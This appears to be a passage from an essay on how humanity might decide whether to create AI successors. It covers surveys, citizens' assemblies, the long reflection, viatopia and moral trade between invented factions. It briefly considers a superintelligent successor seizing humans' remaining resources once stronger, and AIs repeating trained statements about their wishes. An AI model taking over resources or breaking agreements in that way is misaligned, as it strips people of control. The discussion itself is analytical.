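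The public doesn't seem to think majorities should settle everything either. In the Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), Americans' top choices for who should decide how advanced AI is developed included international scientific organisations and national regulators. Participants in the eighth Global Dialogue wanted a large representative council to run a worldwide AI fund, but 48 per cent would choose its members for their expertise and 34 per cent by election. Neither survey separated the question of whether an AI is safe, which scientists can judge, from the question of whether it should replace people, on which they have no special authority.

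A more practical problem with the present arrangement is that the United States and China are discussing superintelligence in private, although people trust them less than the European Union to regulate AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites Pew's finding that in 25 countries a median of 53 per cent trust the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China.

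### After a briefing

In 1969 a Harris poll found that most Americans thought fertilising a human egg outside the body was against God's will. By 1978, when the first baby conceived this way was born, more than half said they would use the method if they could not otherwise have children, so opinion had not been settled in 1969. Awad and colleagues expect something similar with driverless cars, since people may feel differently once the victims are identifiable people. But people changed their minds about test-tube babies after seeing a healthy one, and the world cannot count on being able to try out a successor AI before deciding whether to create one.

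Discussion is the obvious substitute for experience, and people who take part often ask for more of it. According to the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-sponsored meeting on internet policy, members of an earlier global citizens' dialogue felt they knew too little about AI to discuss it properly. In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing five divisive issues in mixed groups, with balanced briefings. Republicans and Democrats moved much closer together than those in a control group did. In Colorado in 2005, Cass Sunstein and colleagues instead grouped liberals with liberals and conservatives with conservatives. After discussing subjects including a climate treaty, the two sides were further apart than before.

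Discussion can narrow or widen disagreements, depending on who takes part. Sixty national assemblies on human enhancement might leave countries more divided than they are now, even if each one was well run. Nobody has yet shown that discussion across borders brings countries closer on anything like the future of humanity. The Global Assembly brought together members from different countries but had no control group, and Global Dialogues participants read and vote on each other's answers rather than debate them. Tech Policy Press reported that Stanford University planned live discussions about AI agents among thousands of people in the United States and India, which could test this on a narrower subject. *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (2025) describes how ordinary people in Nigeria, Japan and Germany spent several hours discussing a more open question, namely what a desirable future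 with generative AI would look like in education, public service or the arts.

In 2022, a British citizens' jury on embryo editing consisted of 21 people with personal experience of genetic disease. After four days, 17 of them wanted the government to consider changing the law to allow editing for serious conditions. They were better informed than the average voter, but they also had more to gain, and a jury of people who live contentedly with a disability might have voted the other way.

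Whoever writes the briefing also has a lot of influence. The nine experts who advised the Global Assembly could rely on decades of climate science. For a transition beyond humanity, even choosing the experts would be contentious, because Yampolskiy and Faggella would give the members very different accounts of what a posthuman future might be worth. Letting both speak would be fairer than choosing one, but the members would still have to base their decision on guesses about kinds of minds that nobody has encountered.

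### People who cannot be asked

All these surveys leave out the people who would live longest with the decision. Pew polls adults, but nearly three in ten people now alive are children, and none of the surveys includes people not yet born. Some governments have appointed officials to speak for future generations. From 2001, Israel's parliament had a Commission for Future Generations that could delay bills by demanding time to examine them, but members of parliament found it a nuisance and let it lapse after one five-year term. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner who can review what public bodies do but cannot overrule them.

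Ordinary people can also represent future generations. In a 2017 experiment by Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues, small groups chose between taking more money for themselves and leaving more for the groups that came after them. 28 per cent of groups chose to leave more, rising to 60 per cent when one member was assigned to represent the later groups. An assembly on humanity's future could reserve some seats for people with this role at almost no cost.

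But everyone in that experiment knew that the later groups wanted money. A delegate for the year 2150 would not know whether to speak for unmodified humans, people with edited genes or AIs, because the assembly's decision would determine which of them exist. Whichever came to exist would probably be glad of the decision. Delegates who imagine themselves as contented posthumans will vote for posthumans, so the vote will only repeat an assumption built into the exercise. Delegates for future generations are more useful for defending what almost any successor would want, such as a habitable planet and the freedom to change course.

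Digital minds raise the same difficulty, with the added problem that nobody knows whether any exist. In a 2023 Sentience Institute survey, one in five American adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient, 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69 per cent supported a ban on creating it. These positions are consistent, since a person can oppose creating sentient AI and still think it should have rights if it is created. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* (2026), 36 per cent of respondents had felt that an AI understood their emotions or seemed conscious. The report presents this as the much stronger claim that one in three people worldwide believe their AI might be conscious.

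Asking the AIs themselves is easy. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to interview its models before retiring them and to record any preferences they had about future models, but it did not promise to act on the answers. Companies train their AIs to talk in a certain way, so an AI that says it is happy to serve, or longs to be free, may only be repeating what it learned. Giving AIs a vote would be worse, because their owner could make a million copies before an election.

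Appointing guardians would be a more cautious way to represent digital minds. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person and gave it two guardians to speak for it, one appointed by the government and one by the river's Māori tribes. A guardian for digital minds could argue before an assembly without voting, and could demand evidence about a system's inner workings instead of relying on what it says. But a guardian would probably find it harder to know what is good for a digital mind than what is good for a river.

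## Deciding slowly: the long reflection and viatopia

Polls and assemblies record what people think after half an hour or a few weeks. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill would like humanity to take far longer to decide its future, perhaps centuries or even a million years, and to avoid irreversible steps in the meantime. They call this period the long reflection. More recently, MacAskill has recommended a broader goal called viatopia, a state of society from which people could steer towards a near-best future without yet knowing what it looks like.

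### Safety, then reflection, then action

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord divides humanity's future into three stages. In the first, people reduce the risk of extinction and other permanent disasters to a very low level and keep it there. He puts that risk at about one in six for this century. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he explains that humanity can't survive such odds for more than a handful of centuries, so the dangerous period will end soon, whether humanity reduces the risk or succumbs to it. In the second stage, people would have "room to breathe" (quoted from the book in *Reading List Preview*, 2022) and would work out which future is best. In the third, they would bring it about.

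Ord hopes the second stage will produce a final answer, which would be the moral truth if there is one and otherwise whatever people would agree on after ideal reflection. If some disputes can't be resolved, he would look for the best compromise between the remaining views, and a note in the book discusses dividing the galaxies between them.

Ord guesses that all this would take centuries or more. MichaelA (2020), in *Quotes about the long reflection*, collects passages from two interviews in which MacAskill thinks on a larger scale. In one he imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in the other he suggests a million years. MacAskill compares this to thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career, because humanity may last for billions of years. (For a species that lasts one billion years, 10,000 years corresponds to about seven hours of an eighty-year life, so he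 is being a little unfair to his own proposal.)

Ordinary life would go on, and Ord expects progress to continue in most fields, as it did during the Renaissance. Only actions that could lock in a large part of the future would have to wait, and only until people were confident they knew broadly what they wanted. His clearest example is settling other galaxies. The journey would take millions of years anyway, so a long delay would make relatively little difference.

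It is less clear whether remaking humanity would have to wait. By Ord's test, handing the world to a successor would have to wait because nobody could undo it, but a gene therapy for one patient would not. MacAskill thinks that a higher IQ, other things being equal, is good on any moral view, and he imagines that "intellectually augmented people" might do some of the reflecting. Stocker objects in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that whether to augment people is one of the main questions the reflection is meant to answer.

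MacAskill is more careful about AI. He would let AI systems produce moral arguments and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, but leave the judgements to people, at least for a long time. Although he is sympathetic to the idea of objective moral truths, he thinks it would be reckless to simply tell an obedient AI to find out what is right and do it.

Stocker also doubts that safety can come first. Removing the risk of nuclear war might require a global government or a single power with all the nuclear weapons, and people should reflect before choosing between them. Ord could answer that some political choices are easier to undo than others. The Soviet Union dissolved after seven decades, but nobody could remove a superintelligence that had taken over. This reply answers only part of the objection, because a world government strong enough to prevent nuclear war might also be strong enough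 to prevent its own dissolution.

### Who would hold the world still?

The economist Robin Hanson goes further. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), he argues against treating irreversible change as exceptional. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an online discussion of the article, quotes the main steps of his argument. Many people's small choices push in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that would be enormously expensive to reverse. Nobody decided that cars should reshape cities, for example. To prevent such changes for centuries, an authority would have to supervise much of ordinary life, which is far more intrusive than watching for bombs and dangerous germs. Hanson thinks this authority would deserve to be called a world government.

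He also doubts that this government would ever end. People who grew up in a static world of discussion might come to see it as the ideal society, and if ending it required a strong consensus, any small group could prevent it.

In reply to a similar worry, MichaelA says the reflection would stop only actions that might be major, irreversible mistakes. That makes the authority much smaller, but it doesn't address gradual changes like the spread of cars, because Ord's test applies to one action at a time and no single car would fail it. Defenders of the long reflection therefore have to choose between policing small changes and accepting that society will drift. Drift seems the better choice, even though people's values would change over the centuries for reasons that had nothing to do with good arguments. An authority that only prevented people from settling other stars, handing control to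 AI or altering whole populations would need something like the inspectors in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. Such inspections would be intrusive, but they fall well short of supervising everything.

Hanson's point about vetoes is harder to answer. Ord suggests a choice that closes off many others could require a large supermajority. If the threshold were 80 per cent, slightly more than a fifth of the world could block such a choice indefinitely. Letting each generation vote on whether to renew the authority's powers would help, but would also let an impatient majority stop the reflection too early.

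In the online discussion, one person argued that even an endless pause would be better than an AI that destroyed humanity, and pointed out that most of human history was almost static. That may be true, but it supports Hanson's fear as much as it answers it, because people who adapt easily to a static world have less reason to end it. Hanson replied that he would prefer an unconstrained "Age of Em" to an eternal reflection. In that future, which he has written about, copies of human minds running on computers take over most of the work. He therefore disagrees with Ord partly about which future to aim for, since he already likes where competition is leading and sees little to gain from a pause.

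The same discussion raised a problem of timing. Ord imagines a reflection lasting several centuries, but AGI and copied minds may arrive much sooner. He puts the control of AI in the first stage, when humanity is still making itself safe and the reflection has not begun, so a successor could arrive before humanity has discussed whether it wants one. The long reflection can inform that choice only if something like the proposed ban on superintelligence comes first and holds.

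Anyone who could gain by acting early would also be tempted to break the pause. Stocker gives the example of a group that wants to be the first to explore the galaxy. The more likely it seems that someone will break the pause, the less reason others have to wait. A pause of 10,000 years would span about 500 generations, most of which would be making sacrifices for people further from them in time than we are from the builders of the pyramids.

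A very fast reflection would avoid much of this. Stocker cites an estimate that all the thinking humans have ever done amounts to about 10³⁶ operations, while a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² every second. If moral philosophy is mostly a matter of computation, such a machine might finish in days. But people would first have to build it, which could set off the disaster they wanted to avoid. They would then have to trust its answer, which MacAskill advises against.

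### Thinking under one authority

A world that paused under one authority might also think less well. MacAskill's favourite example of moral error is Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but still defended slavery. Stocker replies that Aristotle was blind to what his own society depended on, and that philosophers in the long reflection could be blind in the same way. If their society had become safe by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AIs, they might find reasons to think this was acceptable.

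Having only one authority in the world makes such errors harder to correct, because dissenters would have nowhere to go. When John Locke wrote his *Letter Concerning Toleration*, he was in exile in the Netherlands, out of reach of the English government.

In practice, the authority would find it difficult to control what people do without also restricting what they say. The draft treaty on superintelligence would already forbid teaching some kinds of research. People also learn what they value partly by trying things, so a ban on enhanced communities would remove some of the evidence about whether such communities are good. For this reason, *Reading List Preview* argues that the reflection has to involve real contact between people with different ways of life, not just armchair thinking.

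Another concern in the same blog post is who would take part. People who enjoy long reflection might conclude that anyone who disagrees with them hasn't reflected enough. Ord takes the Renaissance as his model, but a minority of artists and scholars made it without asking everyone else whether they wanted it. The participants might also depend on the same few advisers. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that a handful of AI companies now decide the character of systems that will influence how society starts to reflect on big decisions.

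Ord admits that present political debate is far below the standard he has in mind, a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years. *For A Deep Reflection* argues more modestly that careful thought usually improves decisions, whether or not morality is objective, and that it would be a strange coincidence if humanity were already doing exactly the right amount. This is a convincing case for reflecting more than we do now, but it applies just as well to many separate societies reflecting in their own ways. Separate reflection would avoid much of the danger of narrow thinking, though it would make a common pause harder to maintain.

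### Viatopia

MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) describes viatopia as a stopping place on the way to an excellent future. He compares it to the position of a teenager who has no idea what career to choose but gets a good education, or of lost travellers who climb a hill to look around. The long reflection would be one kind of viatopia, but there could be others, and the definition does not require a pause.

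MacAskill contrasts this approach with two others. Utopians describe the perfect society and aim for it, but their descendants are usually horrified by the description. "Protopians", as the futurist Kevin Kelly calls them, solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks this will not be enough when superintelligence brings many enormous problems at once and people have to decide which to tackle first.

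He suggests two sets of conditions. The first are useful whatever a society wants, much as the philosopher John Rawls thought health and freedom are useful to people with any plan of life. They include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and gain from trade, and very little risk of catastrophe. The second help a society choose its direction. It should keep many futures open, encourage people to reflect on their values, arrange its debates so that better arguments win over time, and make decisions in ways that give people as much as possible of what they value. It must also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

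This reverses the order of Faggella's plan, in which people settle their ultimate goals first and work backwards. It is an improvement because delegates who would never agree on a posthuman future could agree on preventing war. But MacAskill's list doesn't solve the problem he finds in protopianism. He asks whether society should speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom, and his list includes both technological capability and low risk but doesn't rank them. Part of Hanson's objection also applies to the last condition, since someone has to protect arrangements that nobody can easily overturn, and could end up protecting them for too long.

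The list also isn't neutral about what should come after present-day humanity. Viatopia would keep open the option of posthumans, which conflicts with the view that they should be ruled out for ever. MacAskill calls the list provisional, and he doesn't yet explain who would decide that a society had reached viatopia or what rule the society would use to choose its next step.

### Whether values would converge

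Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that people probably wouldn't all come to the same conclusion even after long reflection. If they did, the reflection would be worth the delay. The paper builds on an earlier essay's claim that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value, so rough agreement isn't enough. Most people with power would have to arrive at the correct moral view and also want to act on it.

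People already agree on the value of things like health, wealth and freedom, which are useful for almost any purpose. Once technology has supplied these in abundance, people will turn to what they want for its own sake, and they differ about that. Someone who values only pleasure might design a life of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, which would look empty to someone who values the fulfilment of desires. Some present agreement is also the result of pressure. For example, the Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, after a long campaign against it by the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and views that are close now may end up very far apart after much more of it.

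MacAskill and Moorhouse question whether the abolition of slavery and the spread of democracy show that moral views improve over time, since people with modern values will naturally think that history has been moving in the right direction. Liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies, and if so, they could fade once human labour is worth nothing. Past reforms also depended on victims who could protest. Chickens can't protest, and companies could design digital servants that never complain.

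Much of today's moral disagreement comes from factual mistakes, and superintelligent advisers would correct many of them. But politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and people might do the same with AI. Wealth also doesn't seem to make people much more altruistic. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires could give away $800 billion a year in returns without shrinking their fortunes, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that.

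The prospects also depend on what morality is. Moral realists believe there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks. If they are right, good arguments could lead people with very different starting points towards the same view, but that view might be strange and demanding. Some realists think that believing something is right automatically gives a person some motivation to do it. If so, people might prefer not to find out what is right, just as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. If moral beliefs don't automatically motivate people, they might accept the truth without acting on it.

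Anti-realists believe there are no such truths, so nothing outside people's attitudes would lead them to the same views. A person could still try to follow what an ideally informed version of herself would want, but she would first have to decide how far to trust her intuitions, how much to value simple theories, and how far to depart from her present views. Other people would decide differently. Even if two people both became classical utilitarians, who want only to maximise happiness, they would still have to agree on which experiences are best, including many that no human has ever had. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that shared human nature is far too weak to lead people to such a specific view.

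Much of this depends on the target being so precise. If many different futures are nearly as good as the best one, the two utilitarians can tolerate their disagreement, and people only need to agree to avoid the worst outcomes. Even then, the dispute about a successor would remain, because one side considers a future without humans one of the worst outcomes and the other may consider it the best.

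Even people who would eventually agree might never get the chance. They might go extinct, or make an early choice that nobody can undo. Competition might shape the future without anyone choosing it, and a false idea might spread because it is catchy and discourages people from questioning it.

Someone who expects no convergence might decide to seize as much power as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that this would achieve little. A person with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would improve the future, by her own standards, by only a tiny fraction of what total control would bring. She could probably do more good by assuming that people can converge and helping them do so. This argument works for ordinary people but is weaker for a superpower or a leading AI company, which might hope to go from a fifth of the world's power to nearly all of it.

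### Trading instead of agreeing

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about a partial agreement. Perhaps only a minority would find the correct moral view, but that minority might get most of what it wanted through moral trade, in which groups with different values each give up what matters less to them in exchange for what matters more. In one of their examples, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter. He agrees to recycle if she stops littering, and both think the world has improved.

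A minority can do surprisingly well by trading. A millionaire who loves Roman coins with Julius Caesar's portrait can buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's money, because nearly everyone else would rather have the cash. Similarly, people who want a pleasant, recognisable human world could take the Milky Way, while utilitarians took all the other reachable galaxies. Groups can also share the same resources. If one values bliss and another wisdom, they might create beings who have both. Groups with similar values may have less to trade. Two people devoted to different gods would both want the temple, but either could strike a deal with an environmentalist who would be happy with the forest.

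In an invented example, the Keepers want a human civilisation to survive and govern itself. Their satisfaction rises evenly from 0 to 90 per cent as humans' share of the available resources rises from zero to a tenth, then evenly to 100 per cent as that share rises to the whole. The Heralds want a successor to have as much as possible, so their satisfaction equals the successor's share.

| Outcome | Keepers | Heralds |
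|---|---|---|
| The Keepers get 10% and the Heralds 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Each side gets half | 94% | 50% |
| Winner takes all, with even odds | 50% expected | 50% expected |

Compared with an equal division, the Keepers lose 4 points in the trade and the Heralds gain 40. Compared with a contest, each side gains 40, even before counting the damage a contest would do. The 10 to 90 division is better than a contest for both sides unless one of them has at least a 90 per cent chance of winning. If the Heralds had a 95 per cent chance, they would ask for 95 per cent of the resources. That would leave the Keepers with 45 per cent of what they value, still much better than a 5 per cent chance of getting everything.

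### Values that demand everything, and threats

The bargain depends on how much the Keepers want. Here is the same division with three versions of their values.

| What the Keepers want | 10 to 90 division | Even-odds contest |
|---|---|---|
| A human civilisation, for which a tenth is nearly enough | Keepers 90%, Heralds 90% | 50% each |
| As much as possible in human hands | Keepers 10%, Heralds 90% | 50% each |
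| No successor anywhere | Keepers 0%, Heralds 90% | 50% each |

In the second version the two sides could still split everything equally, but each would get 50 per cent, the same as the contest, so the only gain would be avoiding the risk and damage of a fight. In the third version no division is worth anything to the Keepers, so they would rather fight, however poor the odds. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect little gain from trade between groups that always want more and have very particular ideas about how to use it. They also fear that such groups will become more common, since people who are a million times richer will already have satisfied their limited wants.

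Threats can ruin even a good bargain. Suppose the Heralds accept the 10 to 90 division, but then threaten to use 1 per cent of all resources to create simulated people who live in misery, unless the Keepers give up half their share. This misery would lower the Keepers' satisfaction by 60 points.

| | Keepers | Heralds |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 90% | 90% |
| The Keepers give in | 45% | 95% |
| The Keepers refuse and the Heralds go through with it | 30% | 89% |

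The Keepers do better by giving in if they believe the threat. The Heralds would lose a point by carrying it out, so they would have to commit to it in advance to be believed. If the Keepers had also committed never to give in, and neither side knew about the other's commitment, both would end up in the bottom row.

Threats do the most harm if bad things matter much more than good ones, because spending even a small share of resources on carrying out threats could then cancel most of the future's value. Decent groups are less likely to make threats and may lose most of their resources to groups that do. MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that every group would accept a law against threats, or that it would last. They say they have not studied the subject closely, and that researchers publish little about it for fear of giving people ideas.

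In 2018, Tobias Baumann proposed deflecting threats with "surrogate goals". Designers could make an AI care about preventing something harmless as much as it cares about preventing suffering. A blackmailer would then have a reason to threaten the harmless thing, and nobody would suffer if the threat were carried out. This might work for an AI negotiating for the Keepers, but people can't choose to care about something in this way.

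The possibility of trade has made MacAskill less pessimistic. He used to think that a surviving humanity would achieve less than 1 per cent of the value it could, and now puts the figure at 5 to 10 per cent.

### Human rule or a successor

In theory, people who want humanity to remain in charge and people who want a worthy successor are good trading partners. Yampolskiy gives no value to a posthuman future, so he would lose nothing if machines took distant galaxies, as long as humans were safe from them. Faggella hopes for an intelligence far above ours, which has no obvious need for Earth. Most humans would probably care far more about Earth than about any other place. Since the Sun is only one of at least a hundred billion stars in the Milky Way, the human share could be much smaller than a tenth.

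However, "humanity in charge" can mean that humans govern themselves, which requires only a fraction of the resources, or that nothing more powerful than humans exists, which requires all of them, as in the third version of the Keepers' values. A negotiator would have to find out how many people hold each view, and surveys have not measured this. Two thirds of the participants in a Global Dialogue said that AI should never set the rules everyone lives under, but they may have been thinking only of the rules they would live under themselves.

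Enforcement is the biggest practical difficulty. Once the successor controlled most of the resources, it could take the rest whenever it liked. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to make unbreakable contracts possible, but humans would have to trust the superintelligence that enforced the contract. As the Soviet Union would have done under the Baruch Plan, humans would give up their strength first and rely on the other side to keep its promise later.

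The best time to make a deal is while each side still thinks it might lose, because a group that has already won has no selfish reason to share. Under the long reflection, by contrast, people would commit to as little as possible until they had thought. An early deal could fit both aims if it settled only who holds what and left decisions about how to use it for later. For example, governments could promise that the Earth and the nearest stars will stay under human control, and that nobody will claim anything else for 1,000 years. The convention that Forethought proposes for the start of an intelligence explosion could agree on this ban on new claims. The ban would also need enforcement, but it would at least begin while humans could still enforce it.

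Much also depends on who negotiates. In a moral trade, the parties who control resources decide, and all of them must consent to the terms and to any change in them. If a few governments and companies hold all the power, most of humanity's moral views will go unrepresented. A majority vote has the opposite problem, since voters could forbid a successor even in galaxies they will never use. Faggella's supporters are too few to win a vote, so they would have to offer something in return for others' agreement. Any who work for the companies that build AI may have a great deal to offer, while people who merely want to be left alone usually have much less.

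### Agreeing on terms without agreeing on ends

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls asked how a free society could be stable when its citizens will never agree on religion or the meaning of life. He hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which people with different beliefs support the same basic rules, each for their own moral reasons. For example, a Christian may defend religious freedom because she believes forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because he believes people should run their own lives.

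Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce, which lasts only as long as the balance of power. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century tolerated each other where neither could win, and each side would have stopped once it was strong enough to win. A moral trade between the Keepers and the Heralds is closer to a truce. An overlapping consensus would be safer because both sides would keep to the terms even after a successor made one of them much stronger.

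People have agreed on terms before without agreeing on the reasons for them. When UNESCO consulted thinkers from different traditions about human rights in 1947, the French philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that they could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why. By contrast, the negotiations on human cloning went wrong partly because some governments wanted the text to reflect their view of the embryo.

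Both sides of the successor dispute could probably accept a few rules on these terms. One might forbid replacing people against their will. Keepers would support it because human life is precious, and Heralds because a successor that began with a massacre would not be worthy. Another might forbid creating minds that suffer for somebody else's purposes. This rule would also outlaw the threat in the invented example, and the Heralds would have their own reason to obey it.

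Rawls expected such a consensus only among "reasonable" citizens, who offer one another fair terms and accept that honest people can disagree. By this standard, a Keeper who would fight to prevent any successor anywhere is unreasonable, and so is a Herald who would take the Earth because they think humans are wasting it. Rawls was also writing about citizens who grow up under the same institutions and gradually learn to value them. His 1999 account of relations between peoples relied on a much shorter list of principles, such as keeping treaties and respecting basic human rights. A successor might not have grown up under any institutions, and its designers would have to give it reasons to respect the rules before it was strong enough to ignore them.
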